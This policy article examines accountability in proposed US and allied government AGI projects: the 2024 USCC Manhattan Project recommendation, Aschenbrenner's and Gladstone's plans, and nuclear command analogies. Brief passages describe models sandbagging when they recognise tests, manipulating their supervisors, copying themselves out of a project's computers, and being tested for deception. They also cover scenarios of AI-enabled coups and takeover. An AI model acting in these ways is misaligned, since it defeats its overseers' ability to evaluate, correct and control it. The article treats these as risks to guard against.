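# Accountability provisions in proposals for national and allied AGI projects

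## What a government AGI project is, and what accountability would mean in one

In a government AGI project, one or more states would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. In a national project, one government owns the work, directs it or holds an exclusive contract for it. In a multinational project, several governments pay for the work and oversee it together. The idea entered official American politics in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. Researchers and think tanks have since drawn up more detailed designs, which differ widely in who would be in charge.

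They also differ in what they mean by AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. The term has no globally agreed definition, as Money Today's *AI resembling the number one in all fields is coming* (2026) noted in reporting on a meeting about the "AGI era" that South Korea's science ministry held in August 2026. Superintelligence usually means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. American official documents written after September 29, 2026 may use the word much more loosely, for ordinary AI. On that date President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies are to write "super intelligence" instead, and the president's science adviser was given 60 days to draft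 a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

Developers create a model through a training run, a very large computation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The run produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. Deployment means putting the model to use, and internal deployment means using it inside the project, for example to do AI research, before anyone outside has access.

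One argument for government involvement is security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes the leading American laboratories as vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, and asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all of them. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a milder finding from the research organization RAND that, without government help, a company may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. Other arguments concern cost and legitimacy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that if training runs come to cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, only large technology companies, national governments or a US-led group of allies could pay for them. It also argues that a private company has a weak claim to make decisions that affect all of humanity.

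None of this establishes who would control the government's own project. Accountability here means that people outside the project can find out what its leaders are doing and have the power to stop them.

### From contracts to a shared project

State control over AI comes in degrees, with outright ownership at the far end. The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the likely American path as a gradual escalation. The government first gains visibility through mandatory reporting, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. It then imposes conditions, such as a say over risky deployments or limits on releasing weights. Operational integration follows, with classified development work, secure facilities for selected models, and priority access to chips and electricity. In the essay's forecast, formal seizure happens only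 if those steps fail or a crisis intervenes.

In the loosest arrangement, the state is a customer that offers contracts, and a company that dislikes the terms can turn them down. Priority orders give the state more power. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can compel companies to accept contracts that serve national defense, and can direct scarce materials, services and facilities toward them. Hastings-Woodhouse explains how this could produce something close to nationalization without any change of ownership. Frontier training needs enormous numbers of chips, so if the government directed the supply to its own contractor, nobody else could train a competing model. The text of the Act appears to permit this, but people dispute whether a president could do it, especially without the agreement of Congress or the courts. The Act's use on AI has been far more modest. President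 Biden's 2023 order relied on it to make developers report on their largest models, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

In a public-private partnership, the state supplies money, secure sites or computing power, and companies supply the staff and methods. One American version is the government-owned, contractor-operated facility, where the state owns the plant and a company or university runs it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists such partnerships as one form a national project could take, alongside nationalizing existing developers and setting up an independent state project. It adds that a successful national project would probably have to prevent unauthorized AI development elsewhere, by absorbing friendly projects and blocking hostile ones. That would require much more power than building a model, and would leave the government as the only developer.

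Hastings-Woodhouse analyzes this single state-run project without taking a position on whether it is likely or wise. One attraction for safety is that it would have no domestic competitors. Companies in a race have reason to weaken their precautions when a rival pulls ahead, whereas a sole project could set one standard for when to pause and keep to it, though foreign competition would remain.

Allies could also share a project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. It argues that one computing cluster with several decision-makers would probably be safer and harder to misuse. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, models its plan on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications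 network. The project would be multinational, but the United States would run it day to day, and other countries would have real influence over a small number of decisions.

Many observers doubt that governments will go this far. *Soft Nationalization* calls government consolidation of frontier AI legally, politically and practically unlikely, citing the industry's more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. It predicts that the US government will instead add controls one at a time as its security concerns grow. That may well be the better forecast, but gradual control raises much the same accountability problem, because each added control takes away someone's ability to refuse.

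A private AI developer can refuse to support some government uses of its models, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was willing to support lawful national-security work but ruled out mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reportedly pushed back. Whether or not a private vendor should have such a veto over an elected government, nobody in a state-run project would have one unless the founding rules gave it to someone.

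### The position in December 2026

Private companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest models. The American government has become more involved with them during the year without taking them over. In July the administration was dictating which companies could access new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). Trump had floated partial public ownership in June (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). In the autumn he said of stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). A stake would give the public a share of the profits but would not necessarily give the government any say over a training run.

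Two federal programs sound more like an AGI project than they are. The November 2025 executive order behind the Genesis Mission describes the race for AI dominance as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", as quoted in Scientific American. But the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) calls the mission "a national effort to harness AI for science", with more than 15 agencies taking part. Trump announced the second program, the Super Intelligence Force, in October 2026. Its task, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the country in the lead, which is different from building a model.

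China's leading developers are also mostly private or quasi-private firms. The Cairo Review essay describes Beijing as steering them through procurement, model registration, the allocation of computing power and party channels, which reduces its need to own them.

South Korea comes nearer to a state project at the frontier. Its government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) of equity in building a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-source ones, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. Of this, 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and the rest would buy training data. Participating companies must match the public money, and one option is to run the project through a jointly held special purpose company. Work is due to begin in March 2027, according to Lee (2026) in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy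 casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. The announced target is a competitive frontier model rather than AGI. The country's 2026 budget does include AGI "readiness projects", but the private sector leads them, according to Asia Business Daily's *Record-High 10.1 Trillion Won for AI*. As of early October, the ministry had not settled the frontier project's structure, so it was unclear who would control the result.

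Governments have also asked for joint oversight of AI that others build. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Unlike a multinational AGI project, such a body would inspect models rather than build one.

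### What the name "Manhattan Project" implies

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and people who invoke it for AI often mean its large budget, top scientists and deadline, but it was also a way of governing. An army general ran it in secret, Congress funded it with only a handful of members aware of its purpose, and Harry Truman received a full briefing only after becoming president in April 1945. The Interim Committee, a civilian body that advised the president on nuclear policy, was formed that same spring, when the bomb was nearly ready. As Hastings-Woodhouse recounts, four physicists advised the committee, but they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding. Scientists who opposed using the bomb on Japan had to resort to a report and a petition. The project's name is now common in AI policy, and Gibbons (2026) notes in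 *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. People who use the name may want none of the secrecy. The US government commission that pushed for such a project in 2024 stressed public-private partnerships, as Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. But if a plan borrows the name and adds no rules of its own, the wartime arrangement is the only model it offers, which is one reason some writers prefer the Apollo program or Intelsat as a precedent.

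### Five questions for any proposal

The proposals vary in length from one recommendation to a full constitution. Five questions make them comparable:

1. Who may start a large training run?
2. Who may deploy the model, inside the project or outside it?
3. Who sits on the governing body, and how do they vote?
4. What does the legislature learn, and what can it stop?
5. What prevents one leader from commanding the system alone?

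Training comes first because a model can become dangerous before anyone has decided to use it, and because people can steal the finished weights. A rule about training needs a trigger, usually an amount of computation. The Biden order set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and required companies above it to notify the government of their plans, but not to get permission. Where permission is required, the applicant may have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

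Deployment decisions already cause disputes over private models. In mid-2026 the US government directed a temporary restriction on Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had judged ready for release. The Cairo Review essay concluded that officials, laboratories and cloud providers had improvised the decision, and that nobody could say who had the authority to make it. A state project would leave such disputes to government agencies, with no company involved.

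The power to appoint a governing body's members often matters more than its voting rule. On a board of five, a simple majority is three votes and a two-thirds supermajority is four, but the difference matters little if the president can appoint and dismiss all five members at will. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons sites, is better protected because the Senate must confirm its members and no more than three of the five may belong to one party. Its weakness is that the Department of Energy may reject its recommendations, although the department must respond to them.

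A legislature can be well informed about a project and still be unable to stop it. An inspector general, an auditor inside an agency with legal power to see records and issue subpoenas, can keep Congress informed. The Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, but a fast-moving project could train and deploy a model between two reports. To stop a project, Congress needs other means, such as control of the budget or a sunset provision, which ends the program on a set date unless lawmakers renew it.

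Control of nuclear weapons raises the same danger of a single commander. Gibbons notes that an American president alone can decide to launch them, that some other nuclear powers involve more than one person in the decision, and that members of Congress have proposed limits on first use. Gibbons applies the comparison to the heads of AI companies, who decide on their own to release models that could harm millions. It fits a head of government in charge of an AGI project at least as well. A launch order still needs officers to carry it out, and some of them might refuse. An AI system able to do those officers' work would remove that check, unless its builders had designed it to refuse as well. The model spec, the written description of how a model is meant to behave and whose instructions it follows, therefore has constitutional importance.

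### Why use inside the project needs authorization

The public usually learns what a model can do when it is released, because customers try it, outside researchers probe it and journalists write about it. A company has a commercial reason to release its models, but a state project does not have to sell anything, so its leaders could withhold its best model for as long as they liked.

Anthropic at first withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its skill at cyberattacks, and gave it only to selected organizations. By June 2026, according to the Cairo Review essay, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. The public knew about Mythos because Anthropic had announced it, but a classified project would make no announcement. Its leaders could use a more capable model for surveillance, for military planning or against domestic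 opponents without releasing it, so a rule that covered only release would never apply.

The technical risks also begin before a model is released. Hastings-Woodhouse lists several: an outsider could steal the weights of a model in internal use, its own developers could misuse it, and a sufficiently capable model could copy itself out of the project's computers or manipulate the people who supervise it. Testing beforehand gives limited assurance, since a model may recognize that it is being tested and deliberately perform worse than it can. If the project uses each model to help build its successor, capabilities could grow faster than the staff can monitor. Forethought argues that after a large enough burst of such self-improvement, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. That extreme scenario is speculative, but a much smaller burst would be enough to put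 a project's leaders far ahead of any legislature that was waiting for a product launch.

Requiring permission for internal use slows a project down, which matters when its leaders fear a foreign rival. It is also hard to define which uses should need permission, because engineers have to run a model to test it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a board authorize particular uses. The board could, for example, let the project use a model for safety research but not to develop more capable models. It would decide again before the model gained access to more systems, data or computing power.

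## The 2024 US-China Commission recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) made the first official American proposal for an AGI project in its November 2024 report. The proposal is first on the report's list of recommendations and takes up about 130 words of its nearly 800 pages.

Congress created the commission in October 2000, during a debate over closer trade with China, to monitor both Beijing and the executive branch, as commissioner Michael Kuiken explains in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. The leaders of both parties in Congress appoint its 12 members, who hold about six hearings a year and then publish a report. The commission cannot spend money on a program, issue regulations or introduce a bill, so its recommendations are not binding, though some become law. In 2018, Congress adopted many of the commission's 2017 proposals on screening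 foreign investment, according to the USCC's *2025 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2025).

The recommendation appears in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the USCC report's chapter on AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. The commission recommends that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defines AGI inconsistently, as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equaled people would meet the first criterion but not the second, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. This inconsistency matters for accountability because it leaves the program with no obvious end point.

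The commission then names two instruments that would strengthen the executive branch. The first would give it "broad multiyear contracting authority," with funding for AI, cloud and data center companies. The second is a "DX" rating for items that the AI industry uses.

### Multiyear contracts and the yearly vote

Congress normally funds federal agencies one year at a time, and the Antideficiency Act generally forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not yet appropriated. Multiyear contracts are an exception that lets an agency sign for several years of work at once, usually because a company will charge less, or agree to build a factory, if it can count on later orders.

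The Pentagon already has this power for contracts of up to five years and uses it for ships and aircraft. Officials must first find that the contract will save money, that the design is stable and that the technical risk is not excessive. Congress must also approve the largest contracts individually. The design of an AGI system would be hard to describe as stable. The commission asked for "broad" authority, so it presumably wanted Congress to relax conditions like these, though it did not specify which.

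Under multiyear contracting authority, Congress still votes on funding each year, but refusing it becomes more expensive. Suppose the Pentagon signs a five-year contract for data centers at $10 billion a year, with a $12 billion charge if the government cancels after the second year. If Congress became alarmed, it could still refuse to fund the third year. But the government would then pay $2 billion more that year than if it had continued, and it would be left with unfinished buildings.

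Congress could also provide all the money at the start, and "associated funding" is vague enough to include that. A project funded annually stops unless both chambers agree to continue it, while one funded upfront continues unless Congress passes a law to take the money back, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so the president and 34 senators could keep the project going even if everyone else in Congress opposed it.

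### The DX rating and the Defense Production Act

A DX rating would put the project at the front of the queue for supplies. The Commerce Department runs the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which has two priority ratings, DO and DX. Suppliers must fill DO orders before ordinary commercial orders, and DX orders before both. They must also pass the rating on to their own suppliers, so a DX order for servers would become a DX order for the chips inside them, and then for the memory that the chips need.

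The Pentagon reserves the DX rating for a short list of programs. In 2007, it gave the rating to mine-resistant trucks that troops in Iraq urgently needed. The commission asked for a broader rating covering "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". In Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, AI policy analyst Dean Ball writes that this would put the government first in line for every graphics chip Nvidia sells, chips already running in American data centers, electrical transformers, and the models of any company doing AGI research. Ball stresses that a DX rating does not permit the government to seize private assets, but thinks the result would come close to command-and-control powers over whatever the AGI race required.

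The ratings get their legal force from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which makes it a crime for a company to willfully ignore a priority order. The original Act also let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Nationalizing a laboratory outright would therefore almost certainly require a new law.

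The remaining powers could still put a company substantially under state direction, even apart from the control over chip supplies that Hastings-Woodhouse describes. One part of the Act lets the government make purchase commitments and install its own equipment in private plants, so the state could own the computers inside a company's data center. Another lets competitors cooperate under government-approved agreements with some protection from antitrust law, so rival laboratories could share work without merging. The companies would keep their shareholders and get paid, but would lose much of their choice about whom to work for and what to do first.

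It is less clear whether the government could demand a laboratory's best unreleased model. The Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier refuse a priority order for something it does not supply, or that it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A model that a company uses only for its own research might fit that description. But the department can override this exception, so the executive branch could remove the obstacle itself, and a court might have to decide whether it had gone too far. Congress has a further check because most of the Act's powers expire unless it renews them periodically. However, letting them expire to restrain an AI project would also remove powers that support the rest of the defense industry.

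### Who would be in charge

The commission answered part of the question about the legislature and none of the other four. It recommended that Congress create and fund the program, but it did not propose later reports to Congress, an inspector general or an end date.

The recommendation does not assign anyone to approve training runs. That decision would presumably fall to the officials who wrote and signed the contracts. The recommendation also leaves deployment open, and Ball asked whether the military would release AGI to the public or keep it for the government and selected partners. It does not mention use of the model inside the project or establish a governing board. The only official it gives a role is the secretary of defense, who would assign the ratings. Ball also asked who would lead the effort, whether the government would merge the top companies, and who would choose among their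 competing technical approaches.

The recommendation contains no provision to prevent one leader from commanding the system alone. It would give the contracting authority to "the executive branch", which the president heads, and the president could set and change any division of power within it.

In the commission's partial defense, it was advising Congress rather than drafting a bill, and it introduced the two instruments as "among" the actions it recommended, so lawmakers could have added a board and a reporting duty. But when Axios asked what the project would entail, Kuiken said that it would have to work through contracts with AI companies and added, "We sort of left that to the executive branch" (*US China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025).

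The commission wrote more careful rules for less ambitious proposals. In the same chapter, it called for prior approval and continuing oversight of Chinese involvement in American biotechnology companies, and it named the department that should do the work. In its 2025 report, it proposed a public body to finance industry, with a board appointed by the four party leaders in Congress. It gave a task force on robots and other autonomous systems 180 days to report to Congress. One sentence of this kind in the AGI recommendation would have answered one of the five questions, so brevity explains only some of what is missing.

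### The evidence for a race

Ball also complained that the commission gave no reasons for its recommendation. As far as Ball could find, "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else in the report, despite its long discussion of AI. The wording also seemed out of place. In the version Ball quoted, AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, while the chapter uses "surpass". Ball concluded that the passage read "like an insertion", perhaps made by some of the commissioners to test public reaction.

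Kuiken later told Axios about the moment "when I put this idea on the table" with the other commissioners, which suggests that the recommendation began with one member rather than with the staff's research. The other commissioners may still have discussed it.

The chapter's findings do not make an obvious case for an emergency program. The USCC judged that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, and that it and like-minded countries had the advantage in advanced chips. China was investing heavily and wanted to lead the world in AI, but that is different from running a crash program to build AGI. Small errors added to the impression of haste, such as the report's several references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. Its list of recommendations does not mention AI safety. Some critics recalled the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians demanded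 a military buildup to match a Soviet lead that turned out not to exist.

The commissioners made their case mostly in interviews and at hearings. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, told Tong that "China is racing towards AGI" and that countries that exploit rapid technological change first can shift the balance of power. Kuiken argued at a hearing on the report that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage", as The Washington Times (2024) reported.

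Neither statement is evidence about what China was doing, and Kuiken argued that the United States should not wait for such evidence. Kuiken told Axios that Americans should expect to be surprised by China's progress and should not rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them in time. By then, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that surprised many Americans. In May 2025, Kuiken said of China's developers, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain", according to The Washington Times (2025). This is a reasonable way to plan against a secretive rival, and DeepSeek made it more persuasive. But someone who reasons this way will never find a reason to slow down, because they will treat a lack of visible Chinese progress as a sign of concealment. A project based on this assumption needs someone outside it who can question whether the race is real.

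Axios also asked about the danger of losing control of AGI. Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" and said the country would have to confront them, but he preferred that the American government have AGI: "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." The strength of this argument depends on whether American democracy would control the project, and the commission had proposed no way for Congress or the public to do so beyond the initial vote.

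Ball doubted that a race under government command would even favor the United States, since China can build power supplies and concentrate its chips faster when the state orders it. Ball also expected the next generation of large models to disappoint. Progress since then has contradicted that forecast, but the questions about who would be in charge do not depend on it.

### What became of it

The commissioners circulated the report among lawmakers and officials in early 2025. Congress did not create the recommended program, and the Genesis Mission, which the president ordered in November 2025, was not a substitute for it.

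The commission turned to other priorities in its November 2025 report, which has 28 recommendations, ten of them marked as the most important. Nine of those ten are public, and none of the nine calls for an AGI program. The nearest equivalent is a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, for which the commission again presumed that China was racing and probably hiding its best work. The tenth, on "advanced technology competition" with China, is in a classified annex, so the public cannot tell whether it covers AGI.

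By November 2026 the two commissioners who had defended the idea to Axios led the commission, Randall Schriver as chair and Kuiken as vice chair. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to model weights. Radio Free Asia's account of the 30 recommendations, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), describes measures on Chinese models and chip exports but no American AGI program. One measure would require independent security assessments and time-limited permits before anyone in the United States used Chinese open-weight models for sensitive purposes such as critical infrastructure. The commission asked for neither safeguard in 2024, when it recommended an American program to build a far more powerful model.

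A more modest proposal in Congress, Senate bill S. 2604, would have the secretary of defense set up an AGI steering committee by April 1, 2026, according to the legislation tracker Congress Docket. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would lead it, and the other members would be senior Pentagon officials. Congress included a similar committee, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. That committee is meant to study advanced AI and advise on policy, and it has no mandate to build AGI.

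## Chain of command in two security-led proposals: "The Project" and "America's Superintelligence Project"

In June 2024, five months before the commission asked Congress for an AGI program, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would get one whether or not anyone recommended it. The prediction appears in "The Project", a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him, allegedly for leaking information, after he wrote an internal memo criticizing the company's security. In April 2025, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, published *America's Superintelligence Project*, which discusses how such a program could be built and protected. All three worry that China will steal or sabotage the work, and unlike the commission,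 they also discuss who should be in command.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In Aschenbrenner's account, the government does little until AI alarms officials. By 2025 or 2026, AI brings large technology companies more than $100 billion a year and solves problems better than people with doctorates. Alarming demonstrations follow, such as a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon, and perhaps the discovery that Chinese spies are inside the leading laboratories. Around 2026 or 2027, officials start asking whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI, and by 2027 or 2028 they have one. Aschenbrenner compares this with early 2020, when American leaders dismissed the coronavirus and then, within weeks, shut down the country and appropriated trillions of dollars.

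He expects the laboratories to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), much as AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023. He does not expect the government to seize them. The laboratories, the big cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture through defense contracts, and the Pentagon might work with it as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Congress would pay for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

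Britain would also join because Google DeepMind is there, Japan and South Korea because of their place in the chip supply chain, and other NATO members for their industry. Aschenbrenner suggests that the alliance might resemble the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill secretly pooled their work on the atomic bomb. They also agreed not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. A similar consent rule would be a strong check on an American president, but Aschenbrenner says only that allies would provide "helpful checks and balances", not that they would have a veto.

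Aschenbrenner writes that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". But much of the chapter argues for the project, which he calls the only sane option, and he thinks that if it is coming anyway, an early start would be better. He accepts that his forecast could come true and the project still be badly run, and he calls its competence perhaps the most important open variable.

By December 2026, officials had begun to intervene in model releases, but the laboratories were still competitors and Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds the forecasts that gave dates more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and notes that commercial deals and looser export controls do not fit the security response Aschenbrenner expected. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), an early critique, questioned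 the assumptions behind the forecast of AGI by 2027. Progress since then has weakened that objection, but the political forecast does not follow from the technical one, because a government can believe that AGI is close and still prefer to buy it from private companies.

### The "sane chain of command"

Aschenbrenner argues for government control of superintelligence. If a private laboratory builds it first, he says, the laboratory's chief executive will command the most powerful weapon in the country and could plausibly use it to overthrow the government. Democracies put their armies under elected governments, and he thinks they should do the same with superintelligence. He adds that the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested". He is presumably referring to OpenAI's nonprofit board, which dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November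 2023 and took him back within days.

Aschenbrenner points out that the American military could already seize power if it wanted to, and that nobody tries to prevent this by giving private companies their own nuclear arsenals. The country relies instead on its constitution, laws and courts, and on norms such as generals refusing illegal orders. He trusts these institutions and norms because they have lasted for hundreds of years, and writes that the country will need the government's involvement "regardless of the Administration".

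"The Project" specifies only two checks on the AGI project itself: Congress would vote on its funding, and the Senate would confirm key officials. The proposal for Senate confirmation appears in a footnote about how little Congress and the vice president knew of the Manhattan Project. Senators could reject an unsuitable candidate, but once confirmed, the official would answer to the president, who could normally dismiss them. Congress would have to impeach the official to remove them.

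Aschenbrenner assumes that the other checks will carry over from existing institutions. He imagines leaders agonizing over whether to delay a training run by three months when safety measurements look ambiguous and intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights. But he does not say who would make that decision, and he proposes no governing board, voting rule, duty to report to Congress or condition for stopping. Military uses would stay with the government, and companies could pursue civilian ones "once the initial peril has passed", but he does not say who would decide when it had. He acknowledges the problem, complaining that almost no one has worked out what the checks and balances should be.

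Another of his footnotes undercuts the assumption that the old checks will carry over. He writes that a chief executive could stage a coup without the cooperation of the laboratory's employees, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. Elsewhere in Situational Awareness, he expects billions of superintelligent agents to take charge of the economy and the military. If he is right, a president staging a coup would likewise need the cooperation of fewer generals. Elections, courts and Congress would still exist, which is a real advantage over a company, but judges and lawmakers have always depended on other people to enforce their decisions.

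### The Gladstone investigation

The Harrises spent a year on *America's Superintelligence Project* and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers and executives, data center builders and constitutional lawyers. They also spoke to dozens of congressional offices and to experts on nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence, because most of the people quoted are anonymous and the Harrises redacted many passages about sabotage and about the weapons the project might develop. The chapter on the chain of command has no such redactions, so they do not explain why it lacks certain rules.

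"America's Superintelligence Project" is mainly about security. One special forces operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a large data center, and the site's security chief said repairs would take at least six months. Some of the paper's remedies would make outside oversight harder. It recommends building new data centers far from cities, and warns that municipal records and freedom-of-information requests could expose sensitive details. It would also combine the project with offensive operations against foreign rivals from the first day. Few people could know enough to take part in major decisions, and the paper accepts that "the group in control needs to remain small".

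"America's Superintelligence Project" also warns about the risks of putting a small group in control. A political appointee with a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history, and one person at a computer might launch a crippling cyberattack without anyone else knowing. The paper acknowledges that checks take time to develop and slow the work down, but argues that nobody will be able to add them once power has become too concentrated.

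The most important proposal in "America's Superintelligence Project" is that dangerous training runs should need joint approval from several leaders, each representing a different side of the project, such as strategy, security or control over the AI. This is the closest either paper comes to specifying who may start a training run. The proposal doesn't say how many leaders must agree or who would appoint them, so the president might be able to choose and dismiss them all.

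A former senior intelligence executive suggested adding an ombudsman for AI control. "America's Superintelligence Project" calls for at least one full-time ombudsman with deep technical expertise and some authority over development and deployment across the project. The paper predicts that leaders in a race will be tempted by superficial fixes when a model shows worrying behavior, so the ombudsman would report directly to those leaders. This would bring bad news to the top quickly, but an ombudsman who thought the leaders were the problem would need someone else to report to.

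Other rules would apply to the people who operate the models. The project would keep digital records of custody and test how well each model could deceive. For example, testers might use a model to try to convince colleagues of a false but strategically important claim. Once a model became persuasive enough, nobody would be allowed to use it alone.

"America's Superintelligence Project" also calls for overseers to talk constantly and directly to technical staff. It reports that dozens of people in government and at the laboratories complained that company policy teams filter what officials hear. Researchers would have whistleblower protections and a duty to report problems. The chapter on the chain of command names no inspector general or congressional committee to receive those reports, so it is unclear whether a complaint could reach anyone outside the executive branch.

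The Harrises want someone to be able to halt development, but they do not say who. The grounds for halting would be a serious security breach, evidence that superintelligence would be too hard to control, or oversight that is close to failing. They think the Department of Energy is the most likely owner for the project because it has experience with supercomputers, nuclear security and large infrastructure. Most of the specialists they consulted doubted that the government could manage the work day to day. The department would therefore supervise the project, monitoring security, control and the chain of command, while private partners did most of the building.

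"America's Superintelligence Project" proposes that the government pay for oversight directly, since investors have no reason to. To protect the project as a whole from yearly budget disputes that freeze spending, it favors "no-year funding", which does not expire at the end of the fiscal year. The paper notes that Congress rarely grants such funding because doing so gives up some of its power over a program. A large appropriation of this kind would weaken Congress in the same way as upfront funding for the commission's program. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's own demand that the project answer to elected representatives.

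Much of the rest of the chapter lists questions for whoever designs the project, including which decisions count as "major" and how to remove a compromised leader without creating a procedure that another compromised person could abuse. "America's Superintelligence Project" also gives a strategic reason to answer them well. It argues that other countries will have to choose sides in a global race, and that the United States would be more attractive to them if it had publicly committed to democratic oversight.

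### The nuclear analogy

The Harrises call for mechanisms "analogous to the nuclear chain of command" so that no person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. The American nuclear chain of command does not provide that protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, the president needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The command network exists to support that authority, according to the Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and by some estimates comprises 250 separate systems.

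Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, describes what happens after the president decides to launch. The president proves their identity with a code on a plastic card, and a command center turns the order into an encrypted message, which could take as little as a minute. Launch officers open locked safes, compare the codes inside with those in the message, and turn their keys at a set time. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and the missiles launch if two of the crews turn their keys, so six of the ten officers could refuse without stopping the launch. On a submarine, four people reportedly have to take part.

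This is the two-person rule, and it is good at stopping an accident or a rogue officer from starting a war. But it binds only the people who carry out the order. The crews check that an order is authentic, but they are not asked whether it is wise. Presidential control was also meant as a safeguard. President Truman reserved the decision to use the bomb for an elected civilian because he wanted to keep it away from a trigger-happy general.

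An AGI project could copy these arrangements with passwords, hardware keys and paired operators. This would be worth doing because it would make it harder for an engineer to steal the weights or launch a private cyberattack. But the same keys and codes would also work for a president who wanted to misuse the system, or for a project director acting with the president's support.

The Harrises also call it a misconception that the nuclear chain of command always begins with the president, because base commanders can launch in some circumstances. According to Knight-Boyle, commanders once had this authority but no longer do. In 1959 President Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain commanders use nuclear weapons against a major attack if they could not reach the president in time. Between 1957 and 1968, standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union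 and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson revised those orders at his advisers' urging. The last formal delegation appears to have ended in 1992, although many details remain secret.

The Harrises use delegation as a model for decisions that cyber operators would have to make quickly. The history of nuclear delegation is a warning against this. Presidents delegated nuclear authority to save time, but officials gradually concluded that "the risks outweighed the benefits", as General Robert Kehler put it. Kehler is a former head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. Better warning and communications systems also made delegation less necessary.

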